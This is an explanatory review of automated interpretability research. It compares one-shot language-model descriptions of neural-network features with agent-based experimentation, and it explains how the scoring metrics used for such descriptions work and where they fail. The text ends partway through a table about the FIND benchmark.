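# Explaining neural features with language-model agents or with a single model call: what has been measured

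## Neural features, the two ways of explaining them, and how explanations are scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers can inspect every number the model computes when it makes a prediction, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers use these descriptions to try to explain what the numbers represent.

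Researchers produce these descriptions in two main ways. In the usual method, a language model reads passages to which some part of the network responds strongly, and writes a description in a single call. In the newer method, a language model repeatedly writes test inputs, receives measurements of how the network responds, and revises its description. The newer method takes more computation, so the practical question is whether its descriptions are better, and by how much. This is hard to answer partly because "better" has at least four definitions in common use, and a description can do well on one and badly on another.

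### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. For each token, it combines numbers from earlier layers into one number, its activation. A high activation means that the neuron responds strongly to that token in that context. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* argues that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

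Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated patterns. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description of such a neuron can be both accurate and complete, which makes neurons a less obvious choice of what to describe.

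Training can favour mixtures of this sort. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common, mutually exclusive patterns, A to D, each followed by its own next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly after A but can only split its prediction evenly among three tokens after the other patterns. The average loss (a measure of prediction error) is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

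A further suspected cause is superposition, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron of its own. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. The activations of a 512-neuron layer on one token form a list of 512 numbers, x, and the hope is to rewrite that list as a sum of a few meaningful directions:

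x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation on the token, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ should be zero for any given token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a rewriting. Its encoder computes the feature activations, f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where E is a learned table of weights, c is a learned constant and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations, x̂ = Df + b, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Training minimises

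‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest activations.

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the network itself, an SAE feature comes from a separate training run that may have gone well or badly. A description of an SAE feature can therefore score poorly because of a problem with the feature.

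The resulting dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of about 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google, or about 5.5 million features in total. A person spending five minutes on each feature would need around 230 working years, which is why researchers are interested in having a language model write the descriptions.

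### Explaining a feature in one call

In a July 2024 post, for example, the open-source research group EleutherAI discussed a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't".

The one-shot method begins by running the network and its SAE over a large body of text and recording where each feature activates. Paulo and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens. The program then selects example passages for each feature, often those with the highest activation, called the top-activating examples. Some pipelines also sample passages with weaker activations, which affects how broad the description is. Paulo and colleagues give the explainer (the model that writes the description) 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with delimiters around the activating tokens and the activation strengths listed after each passage. The prompt asks for a short summary of the pattern. One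 of their features activates in passages containing "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

Another model call then usually scores that description by checking it against passages the explainer did not read. The explainer does not receive the score, so it does not revise a description that scores poorly.

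The weakness is that the same activating passages can fit several descriptions. Suppose the ten strongest passages for the "stop" feature all contain "don't stop". They fit "the word stop", "stop after don't", "negative commands" and several other descriptions equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) write in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples tell us what a feature does but not what it fails to do. An explainer with only those passages has to choose the description that seems most plausible.

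### Explaining a feature with an agent

An agent, in this setting, is a language model that runs in a loop with access to the network under study. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out the loop in some detail. Their system starts where the one-shot method does, with top-activating passages, but the explainer writes several competing hypotheses instead of one description. For each hypothesis the system then writes a test text that ought to activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, runs it through the network and the SAE, and measures the activation. A further model call compares the measurement with the prediction and returns one of four verdicts:

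- *Accept*: the activation is strong, as the hypothesis predicted.
- *Reject*: repeated tests produce no meaningful activation or contradict the hypothesis.
- *Refine*: the match is partial, so the system rewrites the hypothesis and tests again.
- *Refute*: the result contradicts the prediction, but the system keeps the hypothesis for now and writes a different test, to find out why.

The loop ends when the system has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or when it reaches a turn limit. A final call merges the accepted hypotheses into one description. If two accepted hypotheses do not overlap, the description includes both, which lets the system handle polysemantic features.

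For the "stop" feature, the run might go as follows. The agent tests the hypothesis "the word stop" with the sentence "The bus made a stop", and the activation is zero. It then tests "stop in negative commands" with "Don't stop now", which activates the feature strongly, but so does "The rain won't stop", which is not a command. "You must never stop" gives zero. After four sentences the description is close to correct, and the two zeros helped to refine it as much as the strong activations did.

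A single call can also use some of the evidence that an agent can gather. Researchers can add passages that do not activate the feature to a one-shot prompt. They can also add the results of intervening on the feature, by raising or lowering its activation while the model runs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called TokenChange. They amplify a feature on a fixed set of random prompts, list the tokens whose scores change most, and give the list to an explainer in one call.

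An agent can run new tests to answer questions that arise as it reads the evidence, whereas a single model call has only the evidence it was given. The agent can change one word in a passage that activates the feature and measure again. It can also write sentences that appear in no corpus, or choose an intervention to follow up on an odd result. A one-shot pipeline could collect near-misses in advance, but only by guessing which ones would matter, and the useful near-misses for a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't" differ from those for a feature about bus stops. The agent's additional evidence may not lead to better descriptions in practice, because the agent must also choose informative tests and interpret the results correctly.

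### History: the explain-and-simulate method

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method from which most later work descends. The team, at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in GPT-2 and then to predict the neuron's activations from that description. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the explainer received the top 20 of 50,000 inputs, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The team also had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions based on the measured activations, which raised the scores. The same work therefore introduced both the one-shot method and the basic idea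 of the agent loop.

### What a score has to catch

One can treat a description as a classifier: given a passage, it implies either that the feature will activate or that it will not. Two kinds of error are then possible. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write them in terms of two standard quantities:

recall = (activating inputs that match the description) / (all activating inputs)

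precision = (activating inputs that match the description) / (all inputs that match the description)

Their example is a neuron in an image model that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, since all three pets are animals, but a precision of only 0.5. The description "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. Both measures are needed to identify "pet" as the best description, because "animal" matches it on recall and "dog" matches it on precision.

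The simplest way to check a description, and a very common one, is to see whether it fits the feature's top-activating examples. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring recall, so a sufficiently vague description will always pass.

### The four common scores

*Detection* asks a scorer, a language model that has only the description, to decide for each of a mixed set of passages whether the feature activates on it. If the set holds P activating passages, of which the scorer accepts p, and N others, of which it wrongly accepts n, then

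detection score = (p + N − n) / (P + N)

When the two groups differ in size, researchers often use balanced accuracy instead, which is ½(p/P + (N − n)/N). EleutherAI tested with 50 activating passages and 20 others. A scorer that accepted all 70 would have a plain accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as expected from random guessing.

Detection accounts for both kinds of error, and the scorer need not know which word in the passage activates the feature. How well it catches descriptions that are too broad depends on the N passages. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so randomly drawn passages are usually unrelated to the feature, and almost any description will exclude them. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context, which is the distinction at issue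 with "stop".

*Fuzzing* applies the same test to single tokens. The scorer reads passages in which delimiters surround certain tokens, and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In some passages they do, and in others the marked tokens are picked at random.

fuzzing score = (correct markings accepted + wrong markings rejected) / (all marked passages)

A description can score well on fuzzing if it identifies the right words, even if it is vague about when those words activate the feature. In the version that EleutherAI described, the feature activates on every test passage, so a description is not penalised for also covering passages where the feature does not activate. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer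 correctly approved the marking when shown "This is needed because" with "is needed" marked. When shown whole passages without markings, it could not tell which ones activated the feature, because verbs of that type are very common.

*Simulation* is the score that Bills and colleagues devised. The scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

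simulation score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

where t runs over the tokens and a bar denotes an average. The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The scorer has to find the right tokens and also get their relative strengths right, which makes this the most demanding of the four. A feature that Paulo and colleagues describe as URLs with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, since recognising a marked URL is easy and predicting which fragments of it activate the feature is not.

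Researchers disagree somewhat about how well simulation detects descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI calls it biased toward recall, because a scorer that marked "stop" in every context could still achieve a high correlation. But Oikarinen and colleagues list Pearson correlation among the few measures that pass their sanity checks, which test whether a score drops when a correct set of labels is made too narrow or too wide. The two positions are compatible because the problem comes mostly from the choice of text. To save money, researchers usually compute the correlation on a "top-and-random" sample, which combines the strongest passages with some random ones, and the measure fails the checks on that sample.

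In a hypothetical text of 10,000 tokens, "stop" appears 100 times, and the feature activates only on the 10 that follow "don't" or "won't". If activations are treated as on or off, a scorer that predicts activation on every "stop" gets a correlation of 0.31. If the other 90 uses are removed, as a top-and-random sample would very nearly do, the same predictions get a correlation of 1.

*Generation* reverses the procedure. A language model reads the description and writes new texts that should activate the feature, and the researchers run these texts through the network.

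generation score = (new texts on which the activation exceeds a threshold) / (all new texts)

A description that is too broad scores badly because the writer will produce texts that match it but don't activate the feature. However, a description that is too narrow isn't penalized. If it mentions only "don't stop", the writer will produce ten sentences with "don't stop" and all ten will activate the feature, but the "won't" cases will never be tested. Generation therefore measures the classifier's precision on texts that a language model writes, but not its recall.

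The threshold and the exact form of the test vary between studies. EleutherAI asked for 10 texts per description and counted those that activated the feature. Han and colleagues counted a sentence only if its activation reached half of the highest activation found in the top ten examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and passed the description if the average activation was higher on the first five. This rule is lenient because a single strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough. Generation scores from different papers are therefore not on a common scale, even when they have the same name.

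### One description, two scores

In this invented but typical example, the feature is again the one for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The detection test has 10 activating passages, five with "don't" and five with "won't", and 10 other passages, two of which contain "stop" in a different context.

For example, the description "the word stop" is too broad. The scorer accepts all 10 activating passages and wrongly accepts 2 of the 10 others, so the detection score is (10 + 8)/20 = 0.90. A language model then writes 10 new sentences from the same description. Most are about bus stops or requests to stop shouting, and only 4 include "don't stop" or "won't stop", so the generation score is 4/10 = 0.40.

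| Description | Activating passages accepted | Others wrongly accepted | Detection score | New sentences that activate | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.90 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.75 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

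Both scores rank the correct description first, but they rank the two faulty ones in opposite order. The broad description scores well on detection because eight of the ten other passages have nothing to do with stopping. If all ten contained the word "stop" in a context where the feature is inactive, the broad description's detection score would fall to 0.50, even though neither it nor the feature had changed.

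The choice of test matters when comparing agents with one-shot explainers. An agent that checks its drafts by writing sentences and measuring activations is practicing the task used in the generation test. A one-shot explainer that has read a wide sample of corpus passages is better prepared for a detection test drawn from the same corpus. Two studies using different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same methods and features, without either having made a mistake.

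Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 descriptions and correlated the rankings. Fuzzing correlated fairly well with simulation (0.75) and with detection (0.73), but detection and simulation correlated much less with each other (0.44), even though both are supposed to measure how well a description predicts activations. The comparison did not include generation. EleutherAI had earlier tried generation on 300 descriptions and found that a significant fraction did not lead to sentences that activated the feature. It attributed this to either the writing model or missing context in the descriptions.

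### When the feature is at fault

A generation score may also be low because the feature is unreliable, even if the description is right. Tian and colleagues tested for this without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and measured what share of the new passages activated it. They call this share the feature's sensitivity. It is roughly the generation score that a perfect description would get.

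Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the passages were badly written, human judges compared those that failed to activate the feature with real activating ones, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, against 83% of the real activating passages. One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one activates in its place. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra feature does.

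The proportion is only about 6%, which suggests that when a feature looks interpretable, a low generation score still usually reflects a problem with the description. The true proportion may be higher, because Tian and colleagues kept only features that were common enough to test and that still activated on shortened passages. This excluded about four-fifths of their initial sample of 10,000, probably including the more complicated features. They also made a preliminary observation consistent with the "stop" example: adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

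### Effects on the output

All four scores concern what activates a feature. None measures the feature's effect on the model's output, which can differ from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two concepts, but the passages that activate the feature reveal only the business side.

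Bills and colleagues were aware of the gap and proposed an ablation score to cover it. One replaces the neuron's real activations with those predicted from the description, lets the model run on, and measures how far its output probabilities move from the originals. The score is

1 − (shift with predicted activations) / (shift with the neuron held at its average)

so a description that is no better than the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Atkinson and Feucht note that the procedure is expensive, and that the team mostly used the plain correlation as a substitute. The substitution has a cost. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the GPT-4 descriptions with interventions as well as observations, and according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues they found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named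 in their descriptions.

Later tests steer the model, holding a feature's activation at a raised or lowered level while it runs, and use the text it writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature, and separately two random features, while the model continues openings such as "I think". A judge model then tries to pick which of the three sets of text matches the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions written from top-activating examples generally did worse on this test than descriptions written from the tokens the feature promotes, but better on the test of what activates the feature. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results overall.

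Paulo and colleagues use a related measure, the increase in the description's probability once the scorer has read text produced under the intervention. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure than features with high ones. They call a feature that scores low on fuzzing but does well on this measure an output feature. One example makes the model produce words related to reputation. No simple pattern in the input accounts for this feature, and its detection score was 0.6.

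## One-shot explanation at scale: the EleutherAI pipeline

The best evidence for the one-shot method comes from Paulo and colleagues, who described millions of features and then changed one part of the procedure at a time to see which parts mattered. They released their code as Delphi, an open-source library that later researchers use as a one-shot baseline. The post *Automating interpretability with agents 2* compares against Delphi and also examines how its descriptions fail.

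### Models, features and scores

The team used two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the SAEs read from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and others read from the output of the MLP, the block in each layer that contains the neurons. The Gemma SAEs have about 16,000 or 131,000 features per layer. The article gives the width of the Llama SAEs as 262,000 features in its results and 65,000 in an appendix. The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, at a cost of about $200 per million descriptions.

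The team scored far fewer features than it described, and most of its comparisons use a test set of just over 500 features. For each feature, the scorer judged 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, about the same as guessing.

With the larger Gemma SAE on the residual stream, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Gemma's neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59, even though the team made them easier to describe by counting a neuron as active only where it was among the 32 most active in its layer. The gap was wider in Llama, where residual-stream features scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, while neurons scored 0.55 and 0.53. A one-shot description of a Llama neuron was therefore hardly more useful than a random one, as one would expect if most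 neurons are polysemantic.

Larger dictionaries also scored higher. The 16,000-feature Gemma SAE scored 0.73 and 0.70, a few points below the larger one. The test may account for part of that difference, because text that activates a narrow feature is easier to tell apart from randomly chosen text than text that activates a broad one.

At the median detection score of 0.74, the scorer misjudged about 52 of the 200 passages. Scores varied widely between features, with a quarter below 0.63 and a quarter above 0.85. The inactive passages were also easy to classify, as explained earlier. Paulo and colleagues cite other work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not distinguish a feature from others with similar directions. They suggest drawing harder test passages from these neighbouring features.

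The pipeline also can't describe a feature that never activates in the sample. On average, 15% of the features in each layer of the larger Gemma SAE never activated in the 10 million tokens, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. The choice of text explains much of this, since only 1% never activated on the Pile, a corpus closer to the data used to train those SAEs.

To check the automatic scores, the team asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to correct. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The automatic scores track human judgement fairly well, but not closely enough for a difference of a few hundredths to show which of two methods is better.

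### What changed the scores

The team varied the evidence, the prompt and the explainer, usually on the larger Gemma SAE. The figures below are medians.

| What varied | Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Random, whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
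| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | People (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | Standard, with activation strengths | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Without activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| | With chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The explainer's size had the largest effect, but the gains levelled off quickly. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the fuzzing score by 0.06 and the detection score by 0.04, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, brought no clear further gain. Chain of thought, in which the explainer lists the marked words and their context before it answers, slowed the pipeline considerably and did not raise the scores. Changing the length of the passages made little difference.

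Descriptions written by people scored no better on fuzzing and detection than one-shot descriptions by a 70-billion-parameter model, which is a strong point in favour of the one-shot method. The human descriptions did better on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29, so they may have conveyed more about which tokens activate a feature and how strongly.

Apart from the change of explainer, none of these changes moved a median by more than 0.04, whereas fuzzing scores for the middle half of the features spanned about 0.19. Scores therefore depended much more on the feature than on how the call was set up. In every setting, the explainer read only passages on which the feature activates. The table therefore shows that more evidence of the same kind soon stops helping, but it can't show whether near-misses or interventions would help.

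These results come from 2024 models, and the plateau may be specific to them. Newer one-shot pipelines use other explainers and cover larger networks. For example, Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and their automatic descriptions, covers Gemma 3 27B using descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. These descriptions can be as short as "CI/CD pipeline", a term for software that automatically tests and releases code. Paulo and colleagues thought that shorter descriptions were generally more useful, but noted that none of their scores accounted for length.

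The fuzzing test has changed too. In EleutherAI's July 2024 version, the feature activated on every test passage. The version that Neuronpedia documents adds 100 passages on which the feature is inactive, with randomly chosen tokens marked. This only partly addresses the problem of descriptions that are too broad. The description "the word stop" would lose points only if a random mark landed on "stop" in one of those passages.

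### Strongest activations or the whole range

The choice of example passages had a modest effect on the medians, but a large effect on some individual features, and in both directions.

One feature seems to respond to the letters "buff". When the explainer was shown the passages that activated the feature most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When shown passages from across the whole range of activations, it described words for separation, such as buffers and cushions, along with "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrower one scored 0.80 and 0.74.

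For another feature, the order was reversed. The explanation based on the strongest activations described food and events involving food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both tests. The one based on the whole range vaguely described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Including weaker activations had apparently obscured a pattern that was obvious in the strong ones.

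Descriptions based on the strongest activations were generally better at excluding inactive passages, but worse at recognising passages on which the feature activated weakly. Sampling the whole range of activations improved recall, but risked producing a description so general that it fitted almost anything. Descriptions that are too narrow and too broad can get the same detection score. Suppose the test uses 100 activating passages and 100 inactive ones. A narrow description that matches only the 50 strongest activating passages classifies 150 of the 200 correctly, for a score of 0.75. A broad description that matches all 100 activating passages, but also 50 inactive ones, gets 150 right as well.

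Which fault matters more depends on the purpose. The narrow description works for a researcher who wants to know what a very strong activation means, but not for one who needs to interpret activations of any strength, such as everything active on a single sentence, because it may not cover most of them.

The choice of scoring sample can hide the problem completely. Many earlier pipelines both wrote and tested descriptions on the strongest activations, so the weak ones never affected the score. Even within this study, the ranking of sampling methods depended on the test. Paulo and colleagues also used an embedding score, which uses a small model to turn the description and each passage into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. On that score, descriptions written from the strongest activations did best, at 0.70 against 0.66 to 0.68 for the other two sampling methods.

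### Scoring a description by the effect of an intervention

Choosing different passages won't help much in explaining a feature whose inputs have no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues note that describing a feature by its inputs means approximating all the computation before it, which may be difficult when a highly capable model performs a hard task. Such a feature may still have a simple effect on the next few words. Their intervention scoring is designed for features like this and uses a separate pipeline with its own evidence.

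The team starts with 40 prompts per feature, drawn from across the activation range and cut off at the first token on which the feature activates. Ten prompts go to the explainer and thirty to the scorer. For the explainer, the program raises the feature's activation at the last token of each prompt and lists the next tokens whose probability increased most. If the tokens are "4", "10" and "40" after one prompt and "one" after another, a good description is "numbers". The explainer still works from fixed evidence in a single call, but the evidence shows how the feature changes the model's outputs.

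For scoring, the model continues each of the other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature raised. A scorer then reads each text followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the program records how probable the scorer finds the description as the missing words. With z for the description,

intervention score = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | text without it)]

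For example, if the scorer gives the description "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.10 after the altered text, that prompt contributes ln 5, or about 1.6, to the score. If the description fits both texts equally well, the prompt contributes zero. The score has no fixed maximum, so it can't be compared directly with a detection score.

The same increase may barely affect the model's output for one feature and overwhelm it for another. The team therefore measures an intervention's strength by the average KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from their normal values. For each feature, a search adjusts the increase until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target.

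Two controls support the measure. In later layers, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions scored higher than the same descriptions shuffled among features. The slight advantage of features with low fuzzing scores, mentioned earlier, was found at layer 32 of 42 and doesn't hold throughout the network. In early layers, nearly all features had low intervention scores, so the scores varied too little to show much correlation. The last layer also showed little correlation, and the team could not identify why.

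Intervention scoring can therefore identify as interpretable some features that fuzzing and detection would class as uninterpretable. These features are mostly in later layers, and the method only catches effects that appear within eight tokens. A low detection score thus has at least two possible causes. The description may be bad, or the feature may be better described by its effect on the model's output. Later methods try to address the second cause by describing that effect.

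### Choosing the evidence before the call

If some features are best described by their inputs and others by their outputs, a pipeline could classify each feature before calling the explainer. The post *Not all features are created equal* proposes a method for this called the Auto-Interpretability Router (AIR). Its categories come from work at Anthropic, where input features respond to particular tokens, output features promote particular tokens, and more abstract features lie in between.

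AIR divides these into eight finer categories and prepares a different set of snippets for each. One set contains only the token with the highest activation in each top example, another only the token before it, and another only the token after it. Three more contain short, medium and long stretches of surrounding text. The last two list the tokens that the feature promotes and those it suppresses. An embedding model then scores each set on whether its snippets resemble each other more than expected by chance and whether they differ from snippets for features in general. The explainer receives only the set with the highest score and a short, generic instruction.

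The author tested AIR on 500 random features from transcoders trained on Gemma 3 27B. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to predict a block's output from its input. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote and scored the explanations. The author compared AIR with two existing one-shot prompts, one based on OpenAI's original method and one that Neuronpedia uses. AIR's average fuzzing accuracy was slightly higher than that of the Neuronpedia prompt, the better of the two. Its explainer used about a ninth as many tokens as the Neuronpedia prompt's and about a sixtieth as many as the OpenAI prompt's.

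The OpenAI format is expensive partly because it lists every token on its own line with its activation. EleutherAI had already replaced this with ordinary text and delimiters. AIR also drops the worked examples, the reasoning step and most of the text, and its explainer's answers average fewer than five tokens. The stated savings exclude the cost of the embedding step, which is a reasonable approximation for models of that size.

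The choice of evidence can affect an explanation's score. For example, one feature activates on a slash, but only in "coffee/tea". Neuronpedia prompts the explainer to look first at the strongest tokens and, if they are all the same, to answer with that token. The resulting explanation was "or", which scored 0.45. AIR classified the slash alone as too generic, supplied the short stretches of text, and got "coffee or tea", which scored 0.9. With 20 test passages per feature, these scores correspond to 9 and 18 correct answers.

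AIR can also route a feature wrongly. One feature activates on big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. AIR gave the explainer a column of bare letter O's for this feature, and the explainer described them as exclamations of surprise or uncertainty. An agent could have caught this error with one test sentence, such as "Oh, what a surprise", but AIR has no step that could reveal it.

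The headline accuracy figure needs some caution because it comes from the best of nine embedding models, chosen on the same features used to report it. All nine versions did, however, beat both comparison prompts. AIR also changed the prompt and the evidence together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In the slash example, the instruction in the competing prompt was clearly part of the problem.

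A second version of AIR scored much higher, but it skipped features whose snippets had no common pattern and features best described by the tokens they promote or suppress (output features). The averages for the other prompts still included those features, so the larger gap is partly due to AIR being scored on an easier set. The author's reason for skipping them is sound, but limited. The fuzzing test checks only whether a description picks out the passages that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the output, so even a correct description of an output feature is likely to score poorly.

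### Adding contrast and interventions

The remaining option is to give a single call the kinds of evidence an agent would gather, without letting it choose the tests. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind helps to explain features in two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. These models divide a picture into small patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. The team trained SAEs on those lists.

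In pictures, several properties often occur in the same place, so the top-activating images can leave a feature's meaning open. One feature activates on pale tail feathers, but the same images would also fit tail posture, tail size or birds in flight. The team's method edits each strongly activated patch along the feature's direction,

h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w

where h is the patch's original representation, z is the feature's activation there and w is its direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate decoder turns the edited representation back into a picture. When the team raised the tail feature, the tail became whiter, which points to colour as the relevant property.

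In the test, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, receives some evidence about a feature and two new images, and has to choose the image on which the feature is more active. The test is deliberately hard because the two images are very similar overall, although the feature's activation on one is less than 15% of its activation on the other. The team used four image collections (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet, which covers general objects), with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each combination of collection and model. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

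| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description, from top images | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Top images, bottom images and interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Adding bottom images, on which the feature's activation is lowest, helped most, raising average accuracy by about 5 points. These images can be selected from data the pipeline already has, so they require no new experiments. Adding interventions raised average accuracy by about 1 more point. They improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations and reduced it for ImageNet with DINOv3.

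The gain may have been small partly because the interventions were unreliable. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the image model, the target feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The other pictures could have misled the evaluator. A better decoder might make interventions more useful than they were in this experiment.

Much of the benefit disappeared when the evaluator worked from written descriptions instead of images. On a smaller set of 200 bird features, the team had GPT-5.6 Terra write a one-sentence description from each kind of evidence and then answer from the description alone. Accuracy was 62.9% with descriptions from top images and 67.3% with descriptions from top and bottom images. Adding interventions gave 67.1%, a change smaller than the sampling error of about 1.5 points. When the evaluator saw the same images directly, interventions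 raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to how little information a concise sentence can hold. If they are right, an agent that collects better evidence will face the same limit whenever it has to report its findings in one short description.

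## Agents on known functions and on image neurons: FIND and MAIA

Nobody knows for certain what a real feature responds to, so none of the scores described so far compares a description with the right answer. Researchers can instead build functions whose behaviour they already know and have a language model work out what the functions do. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) published more than 2,000 such functions in *FIND* and used them to test an early interpretability agent. Several of the same researchers then built MAIA, an agent that experiments on neurons in image models. In 2025 another group had people check MAIA's descriptions alongside those of simpler methods.

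The scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because they come from GPT-4 and models of its generation. The comparisons are still useful because they help separate the value of running experiments from the value of starting with good examples.

### Functions with a known answer

FIND contains four types of function, and many of them include a complication that a quick look would miss.

| Type | Simple example | Possible complication |
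|---|---|---|
| Numeric | a straight line or a sine wave | noise, a stretch of random values, or two functions combined |
| String | "apple" becomes "elppa" | two operations in a row |
| Entity | a score for how closely a word relates to plants and botany | a high score for either of two topics |
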